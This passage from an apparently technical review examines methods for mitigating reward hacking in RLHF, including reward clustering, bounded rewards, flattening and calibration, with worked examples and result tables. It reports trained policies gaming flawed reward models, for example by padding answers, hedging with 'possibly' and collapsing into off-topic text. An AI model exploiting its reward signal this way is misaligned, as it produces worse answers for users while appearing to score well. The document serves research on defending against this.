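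### Discounting verdicts that could flip

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider small changes to the reward model rather than to the policy. In GRPO-style training, an answer's advantage, A, is its score minus its group's average score. If the reward model gets the sign of A wrong, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

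The reward model's last layer turns an answer's internal features h into a score w·h plus a constant. If h̄ is the group's average features, changing w by a vector of length ε can move the advantage by at most ε·‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip its sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The SignCert-PO method leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε = 0.2. An answer with an advantage of 2 at feature distance 4 has Δ = 2/4 = 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 1.2. An answer with an advantage of 0.3 at distance 3 has Δ = 0.3/3 = 0.1, so its advantage becomes −0.3, and training discourages an answer that the reward model scored slightly above average. A tuned setting determines what share of each batch is reversed this way, from 10% to 50%.

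Ono and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and three other defenses: a reward-model ensemble with a disagreement penalty, and two methods called BSPO and AdvPO. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a gold model:

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Best other defense | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
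| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The 39-point gain in the first row comes mostly from avoiding a collapse. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Stopping ordinary policy training at exactly the right point would have given most of the benefit without the new method, but the result would still have been about six points below SignCert-PO's peak. Both methods collapsed with a very small KL coefficient of 0.001.

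These gains probably don't come from avoiding narrow peaks. In the toy illustration, the exploits have high scores and unusual features, and the method suppresses them because they are unusual. In the language-model runs, feature distance varied little between answers, and the method mainly discounted answers with small advantages. A version that ignored features still reached 54.3% in the first setting. Discounting small advantages is closer to rounding the scores than to flattening a peak, and it would do nothing against an exploit that wins by a wide margin.

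SignCert-PO also did badly in one test where the Pythia reward model had learned from 2.3 million comparisons instead of 116,000. It reached between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on its setting, while ordinary training reached 64.1%. The reward model nevertheless agreed with the gold model more often on SignCert-PO's answers (61% to 69% of pairs, against 60% for ordinary training). These were single runs, and with about half as much data SignCert-PO was ahead at every setting. But they show that a policy can stay where its reward model is relatively accurate and still produce worse answers.

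### When gradients pass through the judge

The narrow-peak hypothesis has a close precedent in image classification. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker typically finds one by computing how the classifier's output depends on each pixel, then nudging each pixel in the direction that pushes the output toward a wrong label.

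Some training methods for image generators do nearly the same thing by accident. They send the gradient of the judge's score back through the finished image and into the generator's weights, so the generator learns directly which pixel changes raise the score. Reinforcement learning on text uses only the scores of sampled answers, so a language model has to sample an answer on a very narrow peak by chance before training can reinforce it. Narrow peaks are therefore a more likely danger for image generators, which can follow the gradient up them, than for language models.

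Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score nearby. For an image x and a small radius ρ, they approximate it with a single step downhill:

r(x − ρ·∇r/‖∇r‖).

They also shift the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score and compute the update there. The judge itself needs no retraining.

They tracked how far the score dropped under such a step while training the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the judge HPSv2. Training checkpoints with larger drops tended to get lower ratings from two other judges, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Sharpness and poor quality could both have grown with training time, though, without one causing the other. A judge would also look flat by this measure if its gradients were merely hidden, which label smoothing can cause in image classifiers.

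Flattening helped most with a training method called AlignProp. Ordinary AlignProp raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a sign of mild exploitation. With flattening, HPSv2 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. Keeping the generator away from false peaks would not by itself explain the seven-point rise in HPSv2, the training judge. Flattening evidently made optimization work better in general, which makes its effect on exploitation hard to isolate. With DRTune, a stronger training method, flattening barely changed PickScore (21.91 to 21.92).

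PickScore and ImageReward are also learned models, so they may share errors with HPSv2. Kim and Sim added a study with 17 human raters but consider it too small for firm conclusions.

### Flattening the judge itself

These methods protect the policy during training but leave the reward model as exploitable as before. As designed, they don't help a developer who uses best-of-n, which involves no training. Wu and colleagues instead retrained the reward model, adding a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently.

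| Source | What the method flattens against | Does the judge change? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Changes to the policy's weights | No |
| Ono and colleagues | Changes to the judge's last layer, in calculation only | No, but the policy's updates do |
| Kim and Sim | Changes to the image and the generator's weights | No, but the gradients taken from it do |
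| Wu and colleagues | Changes to the wording | Yes |

Retraining lowered accuracy on RewardBench's original chat questions from 93.6% to 90.5%, and on its original safety questions from 84.6% to 78.9%. On edited versions of the same questions, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6% for chat but fell from 75.3% to 73.1% for safety. Even so, outputs chosen by the flatter reward model, or written by models trained with it, won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using an ordinary reward model.

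Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training gave almost no protection against an intensive search for harmful edits. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results, because they used fixed edits that didn't adapt to the reward model. A policy under strong optimization pressure is more like a search than a set of fixed edits.

Smoothing a reward model may not have to make it less accurate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines vision-language judges that score a recorded trajectory against a written instruction, and finds that rewording the instruction can reverse their rankings. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases only partly fixed this. Training the judges to give consistent scores improved both robustness and accuracy.

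### Exploits on broad hills

In the one-dimensional example, an exploit of height 2 and width 1 gives the policy an average score of 1.92 at s = 0.3, twice that of the good answers. The exploit still scores highest after flattening because its peak is as wide as that of the good answers.

A general bias toward length is such an exploit. Suppose a judge adds 0.01 points per word, while true quality doesn't depend on length. A ten-word difference changes the score by 0.1 points, which moves the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%, so no pair of neighboring answers looks suspicious. But an answer with 400 extra words gains four points, enough to multiply its odds by about 55 at a KL coefficient of 1. Paraphrasing the answer or slightly changing the policy's weights still leaves it long.

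Ono and colleagues suggest that verbose answers may have unusual features, in which case their method would discount those answers. That could help while most answers in a group are short, but once the policy always writes at length, a long answer is no longer unusual in its group.

Gradient regularization could make this kind of exploit worse, since it steers the policy toward flat regions whether or not the judge is right about them. The paper proposing the method raises this possibility but reports no observed cases and no known judge with flat regions where it is wrong. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, whose shared biases led policies to double the length of their summaries, are plausible candidates for such a judge.

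The language-model experiments could hardly have revealed the problem, because they capped answer length. The AlpacaFarm tests of gradient regularization allowed 106 tokens (word fragments), and Ono and colleagues allowed 53 or 63, so a policy had little room to exploit a preference for long answers.

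## The case for coarser or bounded scores

If a judge adds 0.01 points per word, the longest answer scores highest even when every answer in a group is equally good. Coarser scoring would remove the incentive to add words by giving all the good answers the same score. A related proposal limits the reward for extreme scores, so that a policy gains little from raising an already high score. Both approaches discard some of what the reward model has learned, on the theory that what they discard is mostly error.

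### Equal answers, unequal scores

*Discretizing Reward Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a prompt that asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The public reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, though both answers are correct. Jack Sock, an incorrect answer, scores higher than Farah at −18.8. With a KL coefficient of 1, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers would multiply the odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by about 66 million.

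Giving equally good answers different scores makes a reward model exploitable when the difference comes from something a policy can produce in ever larger amounts, such as length or a certain tone. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. Its opposite is specificity, the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores more than ε higher. At ε = 0, accuracy is the average of specificity and discriminative ability, weighted by the shares of equal and unequal pairs. Most benchmarks contain only unequal pairs, so their accuracy measures only discriminative ability.

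### A perfect ranking that a policy can exploit

The proof of this is short. Suppose that true quality u comes in whole-number levels and that the reward model's score is

r = s·u + d + η,

where s is the number of points per level, d is a constant, and η is a bonus or penalty for something irrelevant, always smaller than s/2. The scores of answers on different levels are at least s apart before the bonuses, which can close the gap by less than s. The better answer therefore always scores higher. But two answers on the same level get the same score only if their bonuses happen to match.

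Suppose the bonuses are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the gap between neighboring quality levels, and score differences of up to εs count as ties. Discriminative ability between neighboring levels is then 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. The average of the two never exceeds 5/6 for any ε. With two quality levels, a score cutoff halfway between them raises both to 100%.

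In a small example with two levels and s = 2, bad answers score 0 and good ones 2, but the reward model adds 0.8 points for a bulleted list and subtracts 0.8 for plain prose. Answers above a threshold of 1 get 2 points, and the rest get 0. The shares are how often the optimal policy gives each answer with a KL coefficient of 1, if all four answers were equally likely at the start.

| Answer | Raw score | Share | Score with threshold | Share |
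|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, list | 2.8 | 73% | 2 | 44% |
| Good, prose | 1.2 | 15% | 2 | 44% |
| Bad, list | 0.8 | 10% | 0 | 6% |
| Bad, prose | −0.8 | 2% | 0 | 6% |

The threshold cuts the share of lists from 83% to 50%, but 88% of answers are good either way. In this example, the raw scores distort the format without lowering quality. Quality would fall only if the policy gained the bonus by giving worse answers, and Viswanathan and colleagues are concerned with cases where the bonus is easier to learn than the task.

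The training algorithm can make this worse, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy has learned to give only good answers, half of them lists. The lists score 2.8 and the other answers 1.2, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1, so training pushes toward lists as strongly as it once pushed toward quality. Cutting the bonus from 0.8 to 0.008 changes nothing, because GRPO still rescales the scores to +1 and −1. With the threshold, all the scores are equal and the update is zero. This is the best argument for making scores tie exactly instead of only shrinking the gaps between them.

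A badly placed threshold can widen the gap between good lists and good prose, though. If it were at 2 instead of 1, good prose would fall into the lower class, and the gap would grow from 1.6 points to 2.

If the bonuses follow a normal distribution, even the best threshold makes some mistakes. When the two quality levels are four standard deviations apart, the threshold lowers the chance that the better answer scores higher from 99.8% to 95.5%, but raises the chance that two equally good answers get the same score from zero to 95.6%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, with two quality levels, the average of discriminative ability and specificity improves for any amount of normal noise and any ε below 1.

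### Grouping answers without knowing their quality

In practice nobody knows where the quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with reward clustering. The reward model scores each answer four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and they use the spread of the four scores as a measure of uncertainty. The algorithm treats the scores as normally distributed and computes the probability that two answers are less than Δ points apart. It then groups the answers so that this probability exceeds a minimum p* for every pair in a group, and assigns the groups consecutive whole numbers from lowest to highest.

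For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 points and p* is 80%. Skywork V1's scores for Djokovic and for Hsieh Su-wei, who won the women's doubles, are 6.9 points apart. If each score had a standard deviation of 2, the probability would be 86% and the two answers would share a group. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be 77% and they wouldn't.

Counterintuitively, more uncertainty therefore makes the algorithm less likely to treat answers as equal. And because p* is above 50% in every setting used, answers whose scores differ by more than Δ can never share a group, however uncertain those scores are. The fixed tolerance seems to determine most of the grouping, which may be why changing the number of dropout runs from 3 to 12 made almost no difference. The team chose Δ and p* for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts.

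They tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where a prompt can have several correct answers. They treated all correct answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They counted two scores as tied if they differed by no more than 10% of the prompt's score range. The last column gives the share of prompts on which every correct answer scored above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct above all wrong |
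|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The average of discriminative ability and specificity rose for all four models. The last column is a strict measure, because a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as a failure, but it does show a drawback of clustering. GRM's clustered scores often put a wrong answer in the same group as a correct one, so a policy gets the same reward for both. Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping the answers didn't improve specificity for any model.

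### A policy that learned to hedge

To test whether clustering protects a policy, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In most of its training pairs, one answer followed precise instructions and the other didn't, but both had the same tone. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the two answers were equally correct, and the preferred answer was the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

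With 20% hedging pairs, the policy trained on raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it hedged more. Asked a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to leave, it answered that the place was a casino, and by step 112 "possibly" appeared in sentence after sentence. The policy trained on clustered scores also answered that the place was a casino, and its answer didn't change after step 64. With 10% hedging pairs, training on raw scores did less damage.

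Clipping, which limits the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly when 20% were. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping may remove the reward for following instructions instead of the reward for hedging.

This experiment suits clustering because the flaw came entirely from pairs of equally correct answers, and clustering discards the differences between such answers. A bias that also appears between good and bad answers, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in human comparisons, would be harder to remove this way.

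### Policies trained on public reward models

The broader test used the four public reward models, two KL coefficients and three benchmarks, which makes 24 comparisons. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using three random seeds for each setting. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and by the same measure it never made the result significantly worse. These are the average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model scores 47.2%:

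| Reward model | KL 0.01, raw → clustered | KL 0.05, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% → 49.6% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% → 45.9% | 48.5% → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% → 38.0% | 20.8% → 45.1% |

The 18-point drop for Skywork V2 isn't significant because the three runs varied widely (standard deviation 28.3 points). In one run, the policy started answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. Some policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, so clustering may not be the cause. Still, the lack of significant losses is partly due to noisy runs.

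Clustering helped most with GRM and ArmoRM, but the policies trained with them still ended up worse than the starting model, so it mostly reduced the harm from training. With Skywork V1, training on raw scores already improved the policy, and clustering added little.

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a simple difference in scale can't explain the gains. But clustering produces more groups in which all the answers tie. Those groups don't change the policy, so weaker optimization pressure may explain some of the gains. All the policy results come from one starting model and one training algorithm.

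### Scores as preference probabilities

Bounding the scores is less drastic, because it can keep every answer in order. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward. The starting model writes a reference answer to each prompt, and the policy's reward is

σ(r − r_ref),

where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the policy's answer and the reference answer. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer beats the reference. Raising an answer's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, whereas raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The method averages this probability over ten reference answers by default, but one works about as well.

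Fu and colleagues give two reasons to limit the reward. In their runs, policies tended to start exploiting the reward model once its score passed a threshold, about 6 in one set of experiments. They also argue that very high rewards destabilize PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and large rewards make its predictions less reliable, which makes the policy's updates erratic.

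They support the second reason with a proof that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Their experiments use γ = 1, where this limit is infinite, so the proof doesn't cover them. In those experiments, the sigmoid still kept each answer's reward between 0 and 1, and the critic's errors were smaller and steadier.

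### Longer stability, same peak

They trained a policy based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using a reward model with about 70% held-out accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. The "best" checkpoint has the highest win rate on a separate test set, so a policy's final checkpoint can score slightly higher on AlpacaEval than its best one.

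| Treatment of the scores | After one epoch of policy training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping around a running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Penalty on squared scores in reward-model training | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaging reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
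| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Without any treatment, the policy collapsed. When asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens". Preference As Reward prevented the collapse, but its best checkpoint was no better than the untreated policy's, so a developer could have done just as well by stopping ordinary policy training at the right moment. The benefit, as Fu and colleagues present it, is a longer period in which stopping is safe.

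We would expect this result if bounding mainly weakens optimization pressure. In the same experiments, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the reward at a fixed value also reduced exploitation. Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores did nearly as well as the sigmoid for one epoch. During a second epoch, rescaling and WARM failed, while Preference As Reward kept a high win rate.

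Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running average, so they rise with the policy's scores and never form a fixed ceiling. Penalizing squared scores restored the correct ranking in the three-arm example, but it didn't prevent the collapse at the strength used here.

A bound also doesn't change which answer scores highest. Suppose a good answer leads the reference by 2 points and an exploit leads it by 10. The sigmoid cuts the gap between them from 8 points to 0.12. But with the KL coefficient of 0.005 used in these runs, the optimal policy still multiplies the initial odds of the exploit over the good answer by exp(0.12/0.005), which is in the tens of billions. It would choose the exploit almost every time, and bounding the reward can only delay that. Fu and colleagues themselves expect exploitation if training goes on long enough.

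They saw no exploitation when they used GRPO instead of PPO, and they think this is probably because GRPO has no critic. However, the policies that learned to hedge were also trained with GRPO, so removing the critic isn't enough to prevent exploitation in general.

### Keeping the average score at zero

Preference As Reward changes the scores after the reward model has produced them. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to prevent extreme scores during reward-model training. They use "overoptimization" to mean the reward model's own overfitting, where its accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls on new prompts and new kinds of answers.

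They trace the problem to the last layer of the network, where a weight vector w turns an answer's feature vector h into a score:

r = ‖w‖·‖h‖·cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments the length of w stayed close to 1. Training therefore widened score gaps by moving the h vectors of chosen and rejected answers farther apart, and the lengths of these vectors became more varied. If an unfamiliar answer happens to produce a vector three times as long as usual, pointing the same way, its score is three times as large.

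Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_BT + λ·(average of all scores in the batch)².

The penalty applies only to the average score in a batch, so it does not stop individual scores from growing large. If every chosen answer scores +10 and every rejected one −10, the average is zero and there is no penalty. Shifting all scores by the same amount can also lower the penalty without changing any preference. Hong and colleagues give a gradient that pulls each answer's score toward zero in proportion to its size, but that is the gradient of a penalty on each squared score. The gradient of their stated penalty pushes every score in the batch in the same direction by the same amount.

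They nevertheless measured much less variation in vector length after training with the penalty. Their theory doesn't explain why it should have this effect.

### New prompts and new writers

To test robustness, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of answers written by 17 language models and labeled by ArmoRM, which served as the gold model. They then tested them in four situations:

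- familiar prompts with new answers from the same 17 models
- new prompts with answers from the same models
- familiar prompts with answers from four other models
- new prompts with answers from those four models

The reward models agreed less with the gold model on new writers than on new prompts. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained without the penalty, the rank correlation with the gold model (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.616 on new prompts and 0.512 on familiar prompts with new writers. The penalty raised these slightly, to 0.620 and 0.525. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither gain exceeded 0.002, although the benefit grew with size within each model family.

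Dividing each score gap by the size of the two scores, which removes vector length from the training loss, performed worst of the five methods in every situation. So large scores contain useful information, even if some are misleading.

The penalty helped the policy more than one would expect from these small gains. When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score stopped improving halfway through with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularized one.

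A larger experiment tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on the RM-Bench benchmark. The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs, in which the difference is subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed. To train a policy, Hong and colleagues used a reward model with a weaker penalty, which scored 52.1% on hard pairs and 85.0% on easy ones. The resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.02% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 8.41% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 39% shorter.

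The shorter answers suggest that the regularized reward model rewarded length less. But the ordinary reward model was a published one from another team, so other differences in training could have contributed.

A similar penalty was less useful in another study. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models for images as well as text, tested the centering penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used in their ensembles but left it out of the final training recipe.

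### What each method throws away

Suppose we add an exploit that scores 12 to the four answers in the list-and-prose example. If clustering puts it in its own group, its lead over the best good answer shrinks from 9.2 points to one step. Preference As Reward, with a reference answer that scores 0, reduces the lead to 0.06. The exploit still ranks first under both methods, so best-of-n would still choose it. Sum-to-zero regularization could change the order because it changes the reward model itself, but its penalty doesn't specifically target exploits.

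Preference As Reward discards only the size of differences among very high and very low scores. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, this lost little useful information at the high end, because the reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference matched the actual win rate well up to about 0.8, and beyond that the win rate fell.

The sum-to-zero penalty formally constrains only the average score, which doesn't indicate which answer is better. In practice it also changed how the reward model ranked answers, and the lower accuracy on easy pairs shows that some of what the penalty removed had been useful.

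Clustering discards the most information because it erases the order of answers within a group. This is harmless if those answers are equally good, but it can be harmful if quality varies continuously. Zhang and colleagues assumed that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, if the reward model ties the best fifth of answers, a strongly optimized policy moves about 1.6 nats from its starting point and reaches an average quality of 0.90. At the same distance, the average is 0.93 with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly and 0.85 with one that reverses the order of the best fifth. Under these assumptions, tying the best answers helps only if the reward model would otherwise rank them worse than chance.

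## Does lower confidence alone change what the policy learns?

Softened labels, shorter training and penalties on large scores all tend to make a reward model less confident. They can also change how it ranks answers, so their results don't show what lower confidence does by itself. Temperature scaling isolates the effect because it changes the model's confidence without changing its ranking. A developer divides every score by the same constant T, chosen so that the predicted preference probabilities match the observed frequencies on held-out comparisons. For example, if answers that lead by 4.6 points win only 90% of the time instead of the predicted 99%, the right T is about 2.1.

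### Order is all that best-of-n uses

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so temperature scaling and any other order-preserving correction don't change which responses it picks, or their true quality, at any n.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained judges to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a bug, and varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. They measured expected calibration error, the average difference between a judge's stated probabilities and the observed success rates. On attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, a judge trained on two successes per failure had an error of 0.121, and one trained on four failures per success had an error of 0.299. When each judge picked the best of 32 attempts at each bug, the better-calibrated judge's picks fixed 71.0% of the bugs, and the other judge's fixed 71.8%.

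Best-of-n needs a different kind of calibration. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a measure that relates an answer's rank within a fixed pool of candidates to its true quality. A reward model does badly on this measure if true quality falls toward the top of its ranking. Strictly increasing transformations of the scores can't change the result, because they preserve the ranking.

### Smaller scores act like a larger KL penalty

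In KL-penalized training, dividing the scores by T does change the optimal policy, but only in a way that a developer could also achieve by changing β:

E[r/T] − β·KL = (1/T)·(E[r] − βT·KL).

The factor 1/T in front doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective, so the optimal policy is the same as with the original scores and a KL coefficient of βT.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. An ordinary answer has true quality 0 and score 0, a good one has quality 1 and score 2, and an exploit has quality −1 and score 4. The starting policy gives them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, for an average quality of 0.08. These are the optimal policies for the original and halved scores:

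| Scores | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.06 |
| Halved | 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.14 |
| Original | 2 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.14 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.06 |

Halving both the scores and β brings the exploit back, and no value of T or β raises the average quality above about 0.144. Comparing a confident reward model with a less confident one therefore requires trying several values of β for each.

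Calibrated scores do make β easier to interpret. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving one answer over another by the odds that an annotator would prefer the first. An overconfident reward model exaggerates the annotator's odds, and a developer who doesn't know this will choose too small a β.

No single change of β can reproduce a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid in Preference As Reward, but the sigmoid also leaves the exploit with the highest reward.

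### Training algorithms that cancel the scale

In GRPO, temperature scaling may not reduce the pressure, because dividing by each group's standard deviation cancels T. The standard version leaves the KL penalty out of this normalization, so the rescaled reward model produces the same updates as the original. T also cancels if it differs between prompts, because all the answers in a group share a prompt. A reward model with low confidence on a whole prompt, which therefore gives all the answers similar scores, exerts as much pressure on that prompt as a confident one.

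Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoid this by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of a score gap affects the policy's update.

The optimizer can also remove a constant scale. Many developers use Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole training loss by a constant has almost no effect. Gao and colleagues relied on this in their gold-model experiment, where all-or-nothing labels left the proxy reward models poorly calibrated. After the experiments, they rescaled the proxies' scores to fit softer labels. They noted that this couldn't affect best-of-n and probably wouldn't have affected their reinforcement learning, apart from slight differences due to details of the algorithm.

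That remark applies to their runs without a KL penalty. With a penalty, Adam rescales the reward and the penalty together, so the balance between them still depends on T.

### When confidence does matter

Adjusting confidence to the strength of the evidence can improve the best attainable policy. In the table's example, suppose the exploit's score of 4 comes from a single lucky comparison, while many comparisons support the good answer's score of 2. A method that accounts for this difference might cut the exploit's score to 0.5 and leave the other scores unchanged. Average quality would then rise to 0.41 at β = 1 and to 0.84 at β = 0.5. Uniform label smoothing couldn't do this in the three-arm example.

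Confidence that varies only between prompts has a more limited effect. If the reward model divides its scores for prompt x by T(x), the optimal policy is the same as if each prompt had its own KL coefficient, β·T(x). The policy moves less where the reward model's confidence is low, which may be useful, but the ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same. The scaling therefore has no effect on best-of-n, and GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation.

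Overconfidence can also change the ranking when a developer adds up scores from several judges. Suppose one judge scores answer A 1.0 point above answer B, which corresponds to a 73% probability that A is preferred. A second judge scores B above A, and its evidence justifies a lead of 0.4 points, or 60%. A should win by 0.6 points. If the second judge is overconfident and gives B a lead of 2.0 points, or 88%, B wins by 1.0 point. Temperature scaling the second judge reduces its lead to 0.4 points, so best-of-n selects A instead of B.

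A developer can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as Bayesian reward models do. This requires a measure of uncertainty separate from the score gap, because a predicted preference of 50% can mean either that two answers are equally good or that the reward model cannot determine which is better.

### A separate score for confidence

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* proposes a variational in-context reward model that makes this distinction. The model takes as part of its input N example comparisons, or demonstrations, that show what kind of answer to prefer. For each answer, it returns a utility u and a confidence s. The predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is μ = σ(u(a) − u(b)), as in an ordinary reward model. The two answers' confidences determine a concentration τ, and μ and τ together define a Beta distribution over possible values of the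 preference probability. A larger τ makes this distribution narrower.

The training loss favors distributions that put the chosen answer's chance of winning near 1, and penalizes their KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, so it weakens as the number of demonstrations grows. The paper proves that the loss for one comparison has a single minimum, at

μ = (N/λ + 1)/(N/λ + 2) and τ = N/λ + 2.

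The best utility gap is therefore log(N/λ + 1). At λ = 0.1, it is about 2.4 with one demonstration and 4.4 with eight, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum.

The proof assumes that μ and τ can take any values for each comparison, while a real network computes them all from the same weights. Even if that assumption held, the result would be closer to uniform label smoothing than to confidence that depends on the evidence. N counts the demonstrations in the input, not the comparisons that support a particular answer. Repeating a comparison a thousand times in the training data wouldn't change its optimal gap, because every copy adds its own penalty. A lucky win seen once and a well-tested preference therefore have the same optimal gap if they have the same N.

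In the main calibration test, the team reversed some demonstrations and checked whether the reward model's choices shifted in proportion. With 32 demonstrations, the full penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.10. This comparison measured only the reward model's predictions.

A separate experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward was u multiplied by a positive function of s, and the demonstrations were eight pairs of right and wrong solutions. The table gives accuracy on the competition problems in MATH500:

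| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.2% |
| Exact match with the known answer | 50.4% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| Variational model, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Variational model, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

The variational model with λ = 0.1 did best, but lower confidence doesn't explain this well. The λ = 0.5 version has a softer target (with eight demonstrations, its optimal gap is 2.8, compared with 4.4 for λ = 0.1), yet it did worse than the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model also used a different base model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, and its scores tracked correctness slightly less well before training began. The experiment provides little evidence about exploitation because it didn't compare the reward with true accuracy as optimization pressure rose.

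Multiplying utility by confidence, which the team calls a heuristic, can also reorder answers arbitrarily. Suppose two answers have utilities of 1 and 2 and confidence weights of 3 and 1. Their rewards are 3 and 2, so the first answer ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both utilities doesn't change any preference probability, but the rewards become −6 and −1, so the second answer ranks higher.

### A defense that hid the gradients

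Research on image classifiers suggests that low confidence can be a misleading sign of robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) presented label smoothing as a defense against adversarial examples, images altered just enough to fool a classifier. They showed that smoothing amounts to penalizing the gaps between a classifier's scores for different classes. Classifiers trained this way resisted four standard attacks better than ordinary classifiers did, and took no longer to train. But they acknowledged in a footnote that more iterations of one attack would have broken the models in two of the settings.

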